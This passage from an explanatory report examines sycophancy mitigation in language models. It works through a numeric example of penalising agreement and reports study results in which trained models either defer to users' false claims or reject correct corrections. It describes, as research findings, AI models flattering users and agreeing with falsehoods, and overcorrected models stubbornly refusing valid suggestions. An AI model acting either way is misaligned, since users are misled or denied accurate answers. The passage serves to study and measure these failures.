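None of these tests covered agreement with beliefs, which would be harder to correct for. A program can count words, but deciding whether an answer endorses an implied opinion takes judgement. The bonus an annotator gives for agreement may also grow with her confidence in the belief, as it did for the rational rater with no motive, so a single number per annotator would fit poorly. Correcting for agreement with the annotator's own opinion would also require a record of her beliefs. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference datasets available to researchers don't reliably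 include even an identifier for each rater.

A correction may also target the wrong thing. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of two biased features, the other stayed in the model. Similarly, an assistant corrected for explicit agreement might still flatter its users.

### Agreeing with users who are right

The main objection to penalising agreement is that users are often right, so a penalty on all agreement could do more harm than good. Shapira and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by applying the penalty only when the user's view is false, but the developer must then know which views are false.

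Suppose that 80 of every 100 users who state a view are right, and that after ordinary training an assistant agrees with 95% of the correct views and 64% of the false ones. A penalty of 0.5 on all agreement, at a strength of 2, lowers the log-odds of agreeing by 1, so the assistant then agrees with 87% of the correct views and 40% of the false ones. Per 100 users, it agrees with about five fewer false views but also about six fewer correct ones. These reductions would be equal if about 76% of users were right.

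Researchers have found this kind of overcorrection. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used 1,000 questions that a model had first answered wrongly. The user then suggested the right answer, adding "I am not sure", and the researchers counted how often the model accepted it. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of three small open models in the study.

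| Method | Correct answers when the user was misleading | Correct suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Training on examples of disagreement with false claims | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| Reinforcement learning that also rewards useful reasoning steps | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Training on examples of disagreement made the model harder to mislead, but it then rejected more than half of users' correct suggestions. Two other models given the same training rejected 65% and 73%. The researchers did not test whether the untreated models accepted correct suggestions, so it is unclear how much of this rejection the training caused. The last method, which the researchers developed, did best on both measures for the first model. It rewards each reasoning step for making the model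 more certain of the correct answer, so it needs questions whose answers the developer knows.

More recent models show a similar trade-off. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggestions that contradicted their initial answers. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Half the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 adopted too few and Sonnet 5 too many compared with a model that accepted all the correct ones and no others.

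This comparison alone doesn't show that reducing sycophancy causes stubbornness, because the two models differ in many ways. However, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also instructed individual models not to defer to users. The models became less likely to defer to users, but also less likely to accept suggestions from trustworthy sources, which the instructions didn't mention. Across the four commercial models in the study, the two declines were strongly correlated (0.87).

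The trade-off may depend partly on how much a model can reason before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when replies were too short for a model to finish reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also made it less able to correct its own mistakes. With longer replies, sycophancy and self-correction were no longer tied together, and self-correction became the larger effect. Longer replies take more compute to generate, though. Reasoning is also not enough by itself, since the model in the table that thought step by step still gave in to most misleading users.

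*Room to Reconsider* recommends that developers check for overcorrection by measuring how often an assistant abandons correct answers and how often it accepts valid corrections. Both measurements require questions with known answers, so developers can't use them when, for example, a user asks whether she was right to leave her husband.
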